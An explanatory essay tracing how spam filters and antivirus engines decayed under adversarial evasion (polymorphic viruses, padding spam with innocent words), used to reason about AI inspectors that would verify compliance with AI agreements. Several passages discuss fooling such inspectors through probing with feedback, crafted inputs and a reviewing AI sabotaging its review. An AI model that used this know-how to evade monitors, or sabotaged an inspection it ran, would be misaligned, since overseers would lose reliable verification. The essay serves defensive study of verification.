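# Spam filtering and malware detection as long records of adversarial adaptation

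## How spam filters and antivirus engines decide, and what it means for them to decay

A spam filter sorts incoming email into messages to deliver and messages to set aside. An antivirus engine checks files and running programs and blocks those that look like malware (viruses, worms and other software written to do harm). Since the late 1980s virus writers, and later spammers, have studied these defenses and changed their viruses and messages to get past them. The makers of the filters and engines have kept responding, which has left a long written record of who changed what, and how quickly.

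That record now matters outside computer security because some proposals for governing AI depend on a similar device, an AI inspector. This is an AI agent that a company or state lets into its systems to check compliance with agreed rules, and that reports only violations. The inspected party would know about the inspector and would probably have time to study it. There is hardly any experience of running such an inspector against a party that wants to fool it, so nobody can say from practice how often it would need updating. In spam filtering and virus detection, people have spent decades trying to fool automatic checks while others measured the results.

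### What detectors look for

A detector is any system that sorts items into permitted and forbidden. The simplest kind keeps a list of exact fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole content of a file. A signature is any stored pattern that marks a known bad item. One signature that the malware analyst Stevens (2017) extracted from ClamAV, a free antivirus engine, consists of a 32-character hash, a file size of 47,616 bytes and the name of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz. Fingerprints almost never flag a harmless file by accident, but according to ClamAV's *File hash signatures*, the match fails if even one byte of the file changes.

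A byte pattern tolerates more change. An analyst picks a fragment of the malware's body, and the engine searches every file for it. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* writes each byte as two hexadecimal digits and uses wildcards for bytes that may vary. The letters "How" are 48 6f 77, so the pattern 48 ?? 77 matches both "How" and "Hew". *Analyzing ClamAV Signatures* (Stevens, 2017) explains, field by field, a real pattern that applies only to the second section of a Windows program and allows a gap of up to ten arbitrary bytes. Encryption defeats this method because an encrypted copy no longer contains the fragment. MITRE's *File Content Rules*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, lists this among the limits of simple signatures.

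Spam filters have relied more on hand-written rules, each with a score. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, tests a message against its rules, adds up the scores of those that match, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, as its *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains. The sample verdict in its default settings file shows a score of 14.0, with 5.0 required, and the matching rules include CALL_FREE, LINES_OF_YELLING and NO_REAL_NAME. No single rule has to be reliable, and a spammer who avoids one rule may still reach the threshold by matching others.

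The same verdict includes an entry called BAYES_99, which comes from a learned classifier, a detector whose rule was fitted statistically to labelled examples. If a word occurs in 400 of 1,000 messages labelled as spam and in 1 of 1,000 labelled as legitimate, the fitting procedure gives that word a heavy weight towards spam, and nobody has to think of a rule about it. The two methods overlap, because people write SpamAssassin's rules but a program fits the scores.

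Two other methods rely little on what an item contains. Behaviour monitoring runs a suspicious program in isolation, or watches it on the user's machine, and counts suspicious actions such as copying itself into other files, overwriting data or hiding its presence. An ordinary entry in Windows's list of installed programs may count as evidence that the program is harmless. Rewriting the code does not help a malware author much if the program still does the same things. Sender reputation ignores the text of a message and checks which server it came from. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes public blacklists of, for example, "open relays", which are badly configured servers that pass on mail for anyone. A receiving server can then refuse all mail from the listed machines. Such blocking can be very broad. During a surge of spam through unprotected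 Asian servers in 2002, some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain countries (Fawcett, 2003, *"In vivo" spam filtering*).

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. The usual rates have different denominators. SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* defines the false positive rate as the share of all legitimate messages that the filter flags, and the false negative rate as the share of all spam that it lets through.

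When a detector produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold, and a threshold that gives fewer false positives also misses more spam or malware. *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008), a SpamAssassin developer's blog post on jmason.ie, gives measured rates at four settings. The last two columns below apply those rates to 1,000,000 messages, half of them spam.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Legitimate messages flagged | Spam messages missed |
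|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% | 2,150 | 1,300 |
| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% | 750 | 4,550 |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% | 500 | 5,650 |
| 5.0 | 0.06% | 1.49% | 300 | 7,450 |

Lowering the threshold from 5.0 to 3.0 catches 6,150 more spam messages and flags 1,850 more legitimate ones. It also cuts total errors by more than half, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would choose 3.0. The developers chose 5.0 because they consider false positives much more dangerous than missed spam. Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 5.0 avoids flagging 200 legitimate messages but lets through 1,800 more spam messages, which makes sense only if losing one legitimate message is at least as bad as receiving roughly nine spam messages. The SpamAssassin 4.0.2 manual still lists 5 as the default and describes it as "quite aggressive".

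It is unclear whether nine to one is reasonable. Fawcett, who worked at Hewlett-Packard, argues that a missed spam message causes slight irritation, while a legitimate message that the filter deletes may be important and vanish without trace. He also cites the technical head of the filtering company BrightMail, who thought that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose, since users must then search the spam folder for it. Researchers had tried ratios of 1, 10 and 100, but Fawcett does not claim to know the right one and thinks only the person who receives the mail can say.

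A defender can always recover some lost detections by accepting more false alarms, so a higher detection rate after a repair means little without the false-positive rate beside it. Apache, the foundation behind SpamAssassin, published a test on 1,025,152 messages in which new rules and scores raised the share of spam caught from 50.0% to 82.8% at the same threshold of 5.0. The share of legitimate mail flagged also rose, from 0.42% to 0.61%, which most people would accept in exchange for catching that much more spam.

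### Evasion, concept drift and a misleading fall in accuracy

Decay is the decline, after release, in the performance of a detector that isn't updated. It can happen because people try to evade the detector, or because email and software change for other reasons.

Evasion means changing an item so that it gets past the detector but still serves its purpose. When filters began to search for telltale words, spammers broke them up with punctuation or with formatting code that mail programs do not display. Readers could still make out the words, but a simple search could not find them. Fawcett reports that some filter makers responded by removing these insertions before the search and counting them as evidence of spam.

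Concept drift is any change over time in the items a detector receives, whether or not anyone intends to fool it. In April 2003 sellers began to advertise decks of playing cards depicting "Iraq's Most Wanted" in enormous volume, mostly through spam. Presumably nobody picked the product to confuse a filter, but a classifier fitted to the mail of 2002 would have had little evidence that its vocabulary indicated spam. A few months later, when the craze had passed, most of those words were again of little use as evidence. Malware also drifts for reasons other than evasion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) repeats a division that Singh and colleagues made in 2012 between three sources of change: malware writers fix bugs and add functions, the compilers and libraries they use change, and they pack or encrypt their programs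 to avoid detection.

Published figures seldom separate the two. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of shift, but *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of malware classifiers, notes that security researchers customarily call all of them concept drift, and does the same. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) makes a more useful distinction, treating adversarial drift as a special kind because it depends on the classifier in use. That suggests asking whether the change would have happened if a different detector had been in place. The playing cards would have gone on sale anyway, but the broken-up words would not have appeared if nobody had been searching for the whole ones.

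A fall in accuracy cannot settle the matter, and may not even mean that the detector has got worse. Fawcett cites one user's mail in which the daily share of spam varied between 32% and 90% within a month. At its default threshold, and with both error rates fixed, the filter above makes about 5 errors per 1,000 messages on a day with 32% spam and about 13 on a day with 90% spam, because it misclassifies spam more often than legitimate mail. Its accuracy drops from 99.5% to 98.7% although neither the filter nor the spammers have changed.

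Separate error rates remove that illusion, but a rise in missed spam could still come from a new product being advertised or from a new disguise. Comparisons between published tests are no more reliable. SpamAssassin missed 1.49% of spam in the 2008 figures and 17.2% in Apache's larger test, both at a threshold of 5.0, but the mail was different, and the 2008 figures assume network checks and a trained Bayesian component. Attributing a fall in detection to evasion requires further evidence, such as that the change came soon after an update, or that it removed only the features the detector relied on and left the rest of the item alone.

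The cause of decay determines what an update achieves. Retraining (refitting the classifier on newer labelled examples) brings the detector up to date with ordinary drift, which doesn't depend on the detector, but evaders change their methods in response. Bhowmick and Hazarika describe spammers who abandoned one way of disguising words because retraining had made it useless, and moved on to another. This may help defenders somewhat, since people who react to a detector are to some degree predictable. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) names adversarial adaptation as one reason malware drift can be forecast, and reports better accuracy on later samples after adding forecast samples to the training data.

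### Three lengths of time

Suppose a filter's makers release a new version on 1 March. Spammers get a new disguise past it on 11 March, the makers ship a repair on 15 March, and the repair works until 14 April. The spammers took ten days to adapt. The response time, from the first successful evasion to a working update in the field, was four days. The repaired filter then worked for thirty days.

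During the response time, defenders have to notice that harmful items are getting through, collect and label examples, build and test an update, and deliver it to every machine that runs the detector. They test largely to catch false positives, and a defender who skips testing to save a day may do more damage than the evader. Fawcett suggested that defenders might speed up the deployment cycle, conceal their methods, or build in some deception.

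The time a repair holds is also the time evaders take to adapt in the next round, but it is worth recording separately because evaders have had practice by then, which they lacked when the detector was first released. If each repair holds for less time than the last, the defenders are losing, even if they respond just as quickly each time.

All of these dates are less precise than they look. By definition, the detector misses a successful evasion, so the recorded date is usually when a person noticed it, and the true response time is longer than the published one. "Held" is also vague, because most detectors fail gradually. Where the data allow, the half-life is a more precise measure. It is the time a fixed detector's detection rate takes to fall to half its starting value.

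### Where an AI inspector differs

The fullest account of the inspector's job is in Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt on certain AI research. One is to have an AI screen all the code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents as well. The AI would output only findings that bear on compliance, for example that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the proprietary details. Scher names two difficulties. The first is that outsiders must be able to verify that the review happens every time it should. The second is that the reviewing AI must be competent, must not be sabotaging the process, and must resist evasion through inputs crafted to make it ignore its instructions.

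Other proposals are similar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a mutually trusted AI system that could confirm complex facts without revealing anything else, but cautions that this needs favourable developments in AI technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a verifier that checks, at a chosen frequency, on parties that may be falsely claiming to comply. In *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* (2026), two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor that reads one side's data, reports to both on questions they have set, and then deletes the data.

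For an inspector, a false positive is an accusation against a party that has kept the rules, and a false negative is a violation that goes unreported. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which outlines an automated "Inspector" for AI regulation, reverses these terms, counting a violator that passes as compliant as a false positive. Even at SpamAssassin's default false-positive rate of 0.06%, an inspector that read a million innocent files would raise 600 false alarms, and the *Design sketches* doubt that present systems are reliable enough to avoid too many false alarms across very large amounts of data.

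Some of the features that would make an inspector acceptable might also slow its repair. Spam filters improved because people kept archives of spam and could label what had got through. An auditor that deletes what it has read leaves nothing to label, and one that outputs only findings gives its operators few chances to notice what it missed. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) even gives an example of a confidential model that may answer only "first" or "second". It also requires that users can verify that the correct model and prompt are running, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) would provide tamper-resistant evidence of the computation from secure hardware. An inspected party with that assurance may also know a good deal about the inspector it has to get past.

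Other differences favour the inspector. A spammer can send a million variants, see which ones arrive, and lose almost nothing when the rest are blocked. An inspected party is known and can be found, and a single failed attempt at evasion could expose it.

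## Viruses that changed their own code, 1987–2001

The first viruses that infected program files were easy to detect because every copy of a virus was identical, so one byte pattern could match them all. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, describes the earliest antivirus products as "glorified string-searching programs" and reports that they worked well for quite a while.

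Speed was at first the main difficulty for scanners, because searching every byte of every program for hundreds of signatures took a long time on the computers of the day. Most viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, so scanners began to search only those parts, reading less than 8 kilobytes per file. In 1992 a Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger defeated this shortcut with Commander Bomber, a virus whose position in a file was hard to predict. Scanners then had to read whole files or find a cleverer way of locating the virus, according to *1992 Michelangelo*, a chapter of virus history supplied by the antivirus firm Dr. Solomon Software.

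### Encrypted bodies and changing decryptors

Cascade, which appeared in 1987, was one of the first viruses to hide its code by encryption. Most of an encrypted virus is scrambled, and a short routine at the front, the decryptor, unscrambles it when someone runs the infected program. Such viruses usually pick a new key for each infection, so the scrambled part looks different every time. But the decryptor has to stay readable because the processor must run it first. Cascade's decryptor was also the same in every copy. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, by Ször and Ferrie, explains that a constant decryptor was usually enough to detect a virus without decrypting the rest of its code.

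Searching for a virus's decryptor caused false positives, because a decryptor might contain only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a shorter signature is more likely to turn up in a harmless program. The search also could not identify the virus behind the decryptor. Nachenberg describes a second check, called "x-raying", in which the scanner tried a few simple decryption schemes on the bytes after a suspicious decryptor and looked for a known virus in the result. This often succeeded because most virus writers used weak encryption.

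Virus writers next varied the decryptor as well. Konstantinou (2008), in *Metamorphic Virus*, calls the 1260 virus, usually dated to 1990, the first known polymorphic virus, meaning one that re-encrypts itself behind a changing decryptor. It scattered do-nothing instructions among the working ones and reordered the working ones where order did not matter. The longest sequence common to all copies was three bytes. If the bytes of a program were random, a scanner searching for a given three-byte sequence would wrongly flag about six in every thousand clean 100-kilobyte programs.

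Writing a polymorphic virus took skill until Dark Avenger published his Mutation Engine. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, researchers first received a virus that used the engine in January 1992 and named it Dedicated. Shortly afterwards they obtained the engine itself, a module that came with the source code of a simple virus and instructions for attaching the module to others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reported that he had put it on several computer bulletin boards and listed a telephone number for technical support, which nobody answered. Konstantinou dates the release to 1991, but January 1992 fits better with the trade press. Virus Bulletin was still discussing whether the engine was "the final nail" in a technical briefing in April 1992.

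The engine could produce billions of different decryptors. A virus author still had to know how to program, but did not need to understand how the engine worked. Alan Solomon, a British researcher who had analysed its code, told The Christian Science Monitor in May 1992 (*New Computer Viruses*) that the engine was "not a threat", although he thought polymorphic viruses in general were "a major pain".

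### Bontchev's tests

Vesselin Bontchev, of the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, tested how well scanners detected about 9,470 different mutations. He reported the results on 5 June 1992 in VIRUS-L Digest, an email forum about computer viruses.

| Scanner | Mutations missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15, with virus data of 15 May | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
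| SCAN 89-B | 4 | 0.04% |
| FindVirus 4.19, with virus data of 3 June | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |
| Detection module for VirHunt | 0 | 0% |

FindVirus was Solomon's own product, and the version that missed 744 mutations was four days old when the newspaper printed his remark. Ször and Ferrie recall that most scanners in Bontchev's tests missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10% of them.

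The programmer who wrote the VirHunt module told Bontchev that he had analysed the engine completely and worked out what it could generate. Most of the other programs seemed to rely on rules of thumb. The engine sometimes produced a decryptor that decrypted nothing and left the virus unencrypted. Bontchev found these copies very hard to detect because there was hardly any decryptor to look for. UTScan found every mutation but was weaker against viruses in general, missing about 160 of the roughly 1,300 in Bontchev's full collection.

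Somebody had circulated a bulletin in the name of McAfee Associates, the maker of SCAN, that presented the four misses as 99.95% effectiveness. McAfee disowned it. Bontchev replied that SCAN, F-Prot and FindVirus had all failed, because a scanner that misses any instance of a virus does not detect that virus.

### How a small miss rate compounds

Bontchev's standard is strict for a good reason. Suppose a virus has infected all 1,000 programs on a machine and the scanner misses 10% of mutations. The first scan finds 900 infected programs, and the owner replaces them from clean backups. The other 100 still carry the virus. As people run them, they infect the 900 replacements, each time with a new decryptor. The next scan finds 810 of those and misses 90, so the number of undetected infected programs is now 190, up from 100.

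Each round of cleaning removes only the detectable copies, so the undetectable ones pile up. After *n* rounds they make up a share of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is more than half after seven rounds and about 90% after 22. Ször and Ferrie describe where this ends, with every file on the machine infected and a scanner that finds nothing. (The calculation assumes that the virus leaves infected files alone and has time to reach all the others between scans.)

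How quickly undetectable copies spread depends heavily on the miss rate. At 7.9%, they reach half of the files in nine rounds. At SCAN's 0.04%, this would take more than 1,600 rounds, and no owner would go on that long. But on a machine with 1,000 infected programs, SCAN had about one chance in three of missing at least one, which is enough to restart the infection. Still, missing four mutations is very different in practice from missing 744, and Bontchev's all-or-nothing verdict does not reflect that difference.

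Other researchers thought 99% detection, or even less, was good enough. An editorial in Virus Bulletin (September 1992) gives their argument that a few detected files are sufficient warning, and that the owner should then delete every program and reinstall from clean originals. Even a poor scanner works well as an alarm against random mutations. If it misses 10% of them, the chance that it misses five infected files in a row is 1 in 100,000.

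An AI inspector would be more like this alarm than a cleaning tool, because it has to establish that a party broke a rule but doesn't have to find every violation. However, the calculation is reassuring only if the misses are random. The Mutation Engine picked decryptors without regard to whether a scanner would detect them. Someone with a copy of the scanner could instead generate many files and use only those it missed, and five such files would be no easier for that scanner to catch than one.

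As Bontchev himself pointed out, tests of this kind can show that a scanner is unreliable but cannot show that it is reliable. A scanner with SCAN's miss rate would pass a test on 1,000 mutations about two times in three. Fridrik Skulason, who wrote F-PROT, ran a much larger test. He generated slightly more than a million samples overnight, and his scanner detected all of them. Virus Bulletin reported the result, but Skulason was its technical editor, so the test was not independent. If the result is accurate, a miss rate above about three in a million is unlikely. With billions of possible decryptors, even a rate that low could leave thousands that the scanner would miss.

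### Cohen's proof and what it leaves open

Fred Cohen, whom Bontchev cited in support of the 100% standard, had proved five years earlier that no program can detect all viruses without error. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that spreads by altering other programs to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Suppose a detector, D, could correctly tell whether any program is a virus. Somebody could then write a program that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D answers "not a virus", and infects nothing if D answers "virus". D would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave, so no perfect detector can exist.

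Cohen uses a similar construction to show that no program can always decide whether two evolved forms of a virus are equivalent. Detecting viruses by their behaviour has the same problem. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, but whether a compiler does this depends on its input, so the detector would have to judge the input by its appearance.

The two positions are compatible, because the proof is about all possible programs and Bontchev was talking about one engine. Cohen grants that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it. His example virus begins with the line 1234567, and a checker that refuses to run programs with that first line stops it. A virus writer who knows about the checker can change the line to 123456, and then the defender needs a new checker. The proof rules out a detector that never needs changing and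 never makes a mistake. It does not establish how often a detector would make mistakes or how soon it would need changing.

*Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files* (Stolz, 1992), a message to the Usenet counterpart of VIRUS-L Digest, outlines how one might prove a detector perfect for a single engine. Analysts would recover the engine's algorithm from a sample, derive from it a description of every decryptor the engine could produce, then write a detector and prove that it covered them all. Stolz thought deriving the description would be the hardest step, but pointed out that the set of decryptors is finite. The VirHunt module's author seems to have done something like this, though without a formal proof.

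For the general case, Cohen suggests a defense that tolerates flagging some harmless programs and missing some viruses. A defender could look for events that are rare in normal use and report a program when they pass a threshold. An attacker who learns the threshold can keep the virus below it, but Cohen thinks the threshold is still worth having because such a virus must spread slowly.

### How long reliable detection took

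According to *1992 Michelangelo*, the better companies very quickly shipped a detector that found between 90% and 99% of Mutation Engine instances, then followed it with one that found them all. A newsletter item from Santa Clara, reproduced in Bishop (1992), in *The Engine that Kills! A Mutating Menance!*, announced on 11 May 1992 that the engine was no threat to protected PCs. Bontchev's table, from less than four weeks later, shows that protection depended on the product.

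The first detectors to pass his test existed by 5 June, about five months after the engine appeared. FindVirus had 744 misses with its virus data of 15 May and one with the data of 3 June, although Bontchev warned that ordinary customers might not have the new version yet. Skulason's million-sample test had taken place by September. In November people were still discussing a complaint that a later version of SCAN missed the engine in one common type of program file.

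The slowest products took far longer. A *COMPARATIVE REVIEW* of antivirus programs gives Microsoft Anti-Virus a detection rate of 9.7% on polymorphic viruses. The newest file in the version tested was dated 31 May 1994. The test set was not limited to the Mutation Engine, so the figure does not measure the response to that engine alone, but it shows how far behind a widely known product could be. A fair estimate is that the best products took five to eight months to respond to the engine and the worst took more than two years.

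The delay seems to have done little harm. Of the 35 UK virus incidents reported to Virus Bulletin in July 1992, none involved a virus that it lists as using the engine, while two involved Cascade, which scanners had long been able to detect. The sample is small, and people do not report infections that their scanners miss. But according to *1992 Michelangelo*, only a dozen or two viruses ever used the engine, because virus authors soon realised that a scanner that detected one would detect the others fairly easily.

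### Generic decryption

Each new polymorphic engine still required a detection program written by hand, which Nachenberg says could take days or months. These programs slowed the scanner, and they were prone to false positives because an elaborate decryptor can look much like ordinary code. In 1995 and 1996 several companies adopted a more general method, generic decryption. It works as follows:

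1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer in software, where the program cannot damage the real one.
2. The emulator runs the program from its first instruction. If a polymorphic virus has infected it, this soon leads to the decryptor.
3. The decryptor does its job and writes the original virus body into the simulated memory.
4. At regular intervals the scanner searches the parts of memory that have changed for ordinary signatures of known virus bodies.
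5. A control module stops the emulation when the scanner finds a virus, or when it has run long enough without finding one.

A polymorphic virus could change its appearance in billions of ways, but it had to decrypt itself to run, and the decrypted body was always the same. Defenders stopped trying to recognise the encrypted forms and instead ran the virus in an emulator until it exposed its body. A new decryptor then no longer helped virus writers much. They had to change the body itself or prevent the emulator from reaching it.

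Nachenberg reports that an analyst could now add detection of a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while its author might have spent weeks or months on the engine. Ször and Ferrie put the analyst's time at a few minutes to a few days. All three worked for Symantec, which sold antivirus software, so they had an interest in a favourable account. There is some independent support in Virus Bulletin's comparative review of January 1997, in which one product, Alwil's AVAST!, detected 100% of the polymorphic test set.

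The method was slow because the scanner had to emulate every program it examined, and nearly all of them were clean. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but at that rate a machine with 1,000 programs would take about three and a half days to scan. Stopping the emulator after 15 instructions would make scanning fast, but a virus could then escape detection by starting with a short stretch of instructions that do nothing. No rule for when to stop is right in every case, for much the same reason that Cohen's perfect detector cannot exist, and each company chose its own compromise.

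Virus writers could exploit the compromise. Bistro, a virus of October 2000, could begin with a block of pointless code that ran for millions of steps. Other viruses behaved differently under emulation or spread only on certain days. A decryptor might use instructions that worked on one model of processor but not on the one the emulator imitated. Nachenberg concludes that simulating about 20 kinds of processor for every file would make the scanner too slow to use.

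Checksumming, an older method, also relied on something a virus normally has to do, which is alter a program in order to spread. Checksumming programs recorded a fingerprint of each program file and raised an alarm if the file changed. The Christian Science Monitor mentions their many false alarms. The Starship virus evaded checksumming by infecting programs only while someone was copying them from the hard disk to a floppy disk, so the files on the hard disk never changed. On the next computer, the checksumming program recorded the infected copy's fingerprint as the original.

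### Metamorphic viruses

Generic decryption relies on finding a constant virus body. A metamorphic virus has none because it rewrites all its code for each new copy, and a fixed version may never exist, even in memory. The idea was known from DOS, the system that preceded Windows on most PCs, and Ször and Ferrie trace how it developed on Windows.

| Virus | Date | What changed between copies | What could still detect it |
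|---|---|---|---|
| Regswap | December 1998 | The processor registers that its instructions used | A byte pattern with wildcards |
| Ghost | May 2000 | The order of its ten subroutines, with 3,628,800 possibilities | Byte patterns |
| Zperm | June 2000 | The position of its instructions, with jumps and junk between them | A detection routine written for the virus |
| Evol | July 2000 | Its instructions and the constants they contained | Emulation up to the point where the virus rebuilt its constants |
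| Zmist | Early 2001 | Its own code and its place within the infected program | Disassembly combined with a record of the order of key instructions |

A large number of variants may not make a virus much harder to detect. Ghost could arrange its subroutines in over three million orders, but the subroutines themselves stayed the same, so a scanner could search for them. Zperm was harder to detect because no search string worked in the file or in memory.

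Zmist took a program apart, inserted its own code among the pieces and rebuilt the program, which usually still ran. Ször and Ferrie call it one of the most complex viruses ever written. When Zmist was encrypted, one section of the infected program was set to take up at least 32 kilobytes more in memory than on disk. Ordinary compressed programs also have such sections, so a scanner that relied on this sign alone would flag many harmless files. Scanners could detect Zmist better by following the program's logic, ignoring junk instructions and checking whether the essential ones came in the expected order. Like generic decryption, this method relied on what the virus had to do, but analysts now had to work that out separately for each virus.

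Detecting a single virus that changed its own code could slow scanning by 5% to 15%, even if the virus had never spread outside research collections. If a scanner could not receive new detection routines in an ordinary update, customers might wait weeks or months for a new version. Most scanners still occasionally missed ACG, a DOS-era metamorphic virus, although it appeared regularly in Virus Bulletin's tests.

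Even so, metamorphic viruses never became common. Konstantinou wrote in 2008 that he knew of no real example in the wild since 2002, and attributed their rarity to the difficulty of writing a decent engine. Such a virus also has to carry its engine in every copy, where analysts can study it. Later malware distributors avoided this by generating variants on their own servers.

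## Bayesian spam filters and the innocent words added to beat them

Antivirus analysts had to study each new virus before their scanners could detect it reliably. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) proposed a spam filter that would avoid this work by learning from each user's own mail. He had spent about six months writing rules by hand. A rule looking only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

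Graham's statistical filter, trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, missed fewer than 5 in every 1,000 spam messages and produced no false positives. Five months later, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reported that 4 of about 1,750 spam messages had got through in a month. By then he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, though he thought the sample was too small to trust. All of these figures come from one person's mail.

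### How the filter combines words

The filter first gives each word a probability. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate messages, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Graham doubled *g* to make false positives less likely, and he kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99. A word that the filter has never seen gets 0.4. For a new message, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence:

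P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

If P is above 0.9, the message counts as spam. The formula assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to arrive, and that each word is independent evidence. Filters that make the second assumption are called "naive" Bayesian filters.

A filter that ignores headers would score the message "Madam: valuable investment" on its three words, which had spam probabilities of about 0.99, 0.82 and 0.86 in Graham's mail. Their product is 0.698. The corresponding product for legitimate mail is 0.01 × 0.18 × 0.14, or 0.000252. The probability that the message is spam is therefore 0.698 / (0.698 + 0.000252), or 0.9996.

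Now suppose the sender adds some words. "Describe" and "continuation" (a programming term) each had a probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail.

| Message | P | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The three original words | 0.9996 | Blocked |
| With "describe" added | 0.97 | Blocked |
| With "describe" and "continuation" added | 0.22 | Delivered |
| With twelve words the filter has never seen | 0.96 | Blocked |

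Each word with a spam probability of 0.01 divides the odds that the message is spam by 99, so two are enough. Twelve unfamiliar words have less effect than two well-chosen ones, and adding more would change nothing because the filter uses only 15 words. The added words don't have to make sense together, since the formula treats each one separately.

This happened to Graham by accident. One spam message got through his filter because it contained the programming language names "perl", "python" and "tcl", and a friend's name, "morris". Few other people's filters would have counted those words as signs of legitimate mail.

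### How many words spammers needed

Graham thought that spammers could not do this deliberately, because they could not find out which words were innocent for a particular person. Others disagreed, and the two sides largely divided by the kind of filter they sold. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) pointed out that two companies selling other kinds of filter claimed that added words worked, while Graham and a company selling a Bayesian filter said they did not. Graham-Cumming also worked on a Bayesian filter, POPFile. When he added random words to spam in 2004, POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages.

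A year later, Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which fits the weights of all the words together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

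| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Made spam easier to detect | Made spam easier to detect |
| The most common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| With feedback, taking the first words that worked | 59 | 20 |
| With feedback, looking for the best words | 29 | 9 |

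The table gives the lowest number where the result depended on the collection of text the attacker used. Random words backfired because so many spammers were already using them that they had become a sign of spam. An attacker without feedback also had to guess which collection would work best. With a list based on Reuters news articles from 1987, an attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy.

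Feedback here means the attacker could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. Finding the first words that worked took about 3,000 to 4,000 tests, and finding the best ones took more than 60,000. Anyone with a Hotmail account could have run these tests. An inspected party with its own copy of an AI inspector could do the same in private, without risking an accusation.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to evade. An attacker with feedback needed to add far fewer words to beat it, because it gave some words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek limited the weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

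Both filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail as spam, partly because users had labelled some messages wrongly. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a rate of 5% and found the filters more vulnerable. Ordinary users would want a rate far below that, so a filter they would accept might fail after even fewer added words.

### What retraining achieved

Lowd and Meek considered two other defenses before turning to retraining. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in plausible text. The filter could also misclassify some messages at random to confuse anyone testing it, but a spammer could send more tests and average out the errors. Ordinary users would also have to put up with the deliberate mistakes.

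Retraining worked much better. Padding spam with words found through feedback reduced the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. Lowd and Meek then padded the spam in a further set of 5,000 messages, added that set to the training data and gave it extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack, with a loss of at most 0.15%.

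Lowd and Meek called these results preliminary, and the results may overstate how well retraining works, for two reasons. Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight based on performance on the test data. More importantly, the simulated spammers kept using the old word lists after the filters had changed. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can cancel the effect of a known list, but it doesn't measure how long a spammer would need to find a new one. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

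Retraining a filter often enough to block padded spam would probably be difficult. At one test message per second, a spammer could find a usable new list of innocent words in about an hour and a very good one in less than a day. Hotmail might have noticed so many tests from one account, but a spammer could have spread them over many accounts. A filter retrained once a week could be open to padding for most of the week.

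People who expected Bayesian filters to keep up with spammers on their own seem to have been disappointed. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) wrote that machine learning had degenerated into a "cat and mouse game" between spammers and filter developers, which the developers had thought they were avoiding.

### One shared filter or millions of personal ones

In Lowd and Meek's test, Hotmail's users all shared one filter, so a list of words that worked on one account worked on the others. Graham wanted each user's filter to be trained on that user's own mail. A word such as "continuation" would then help spam get past his filter but do little to get it past a lawyer's or a nurse's.

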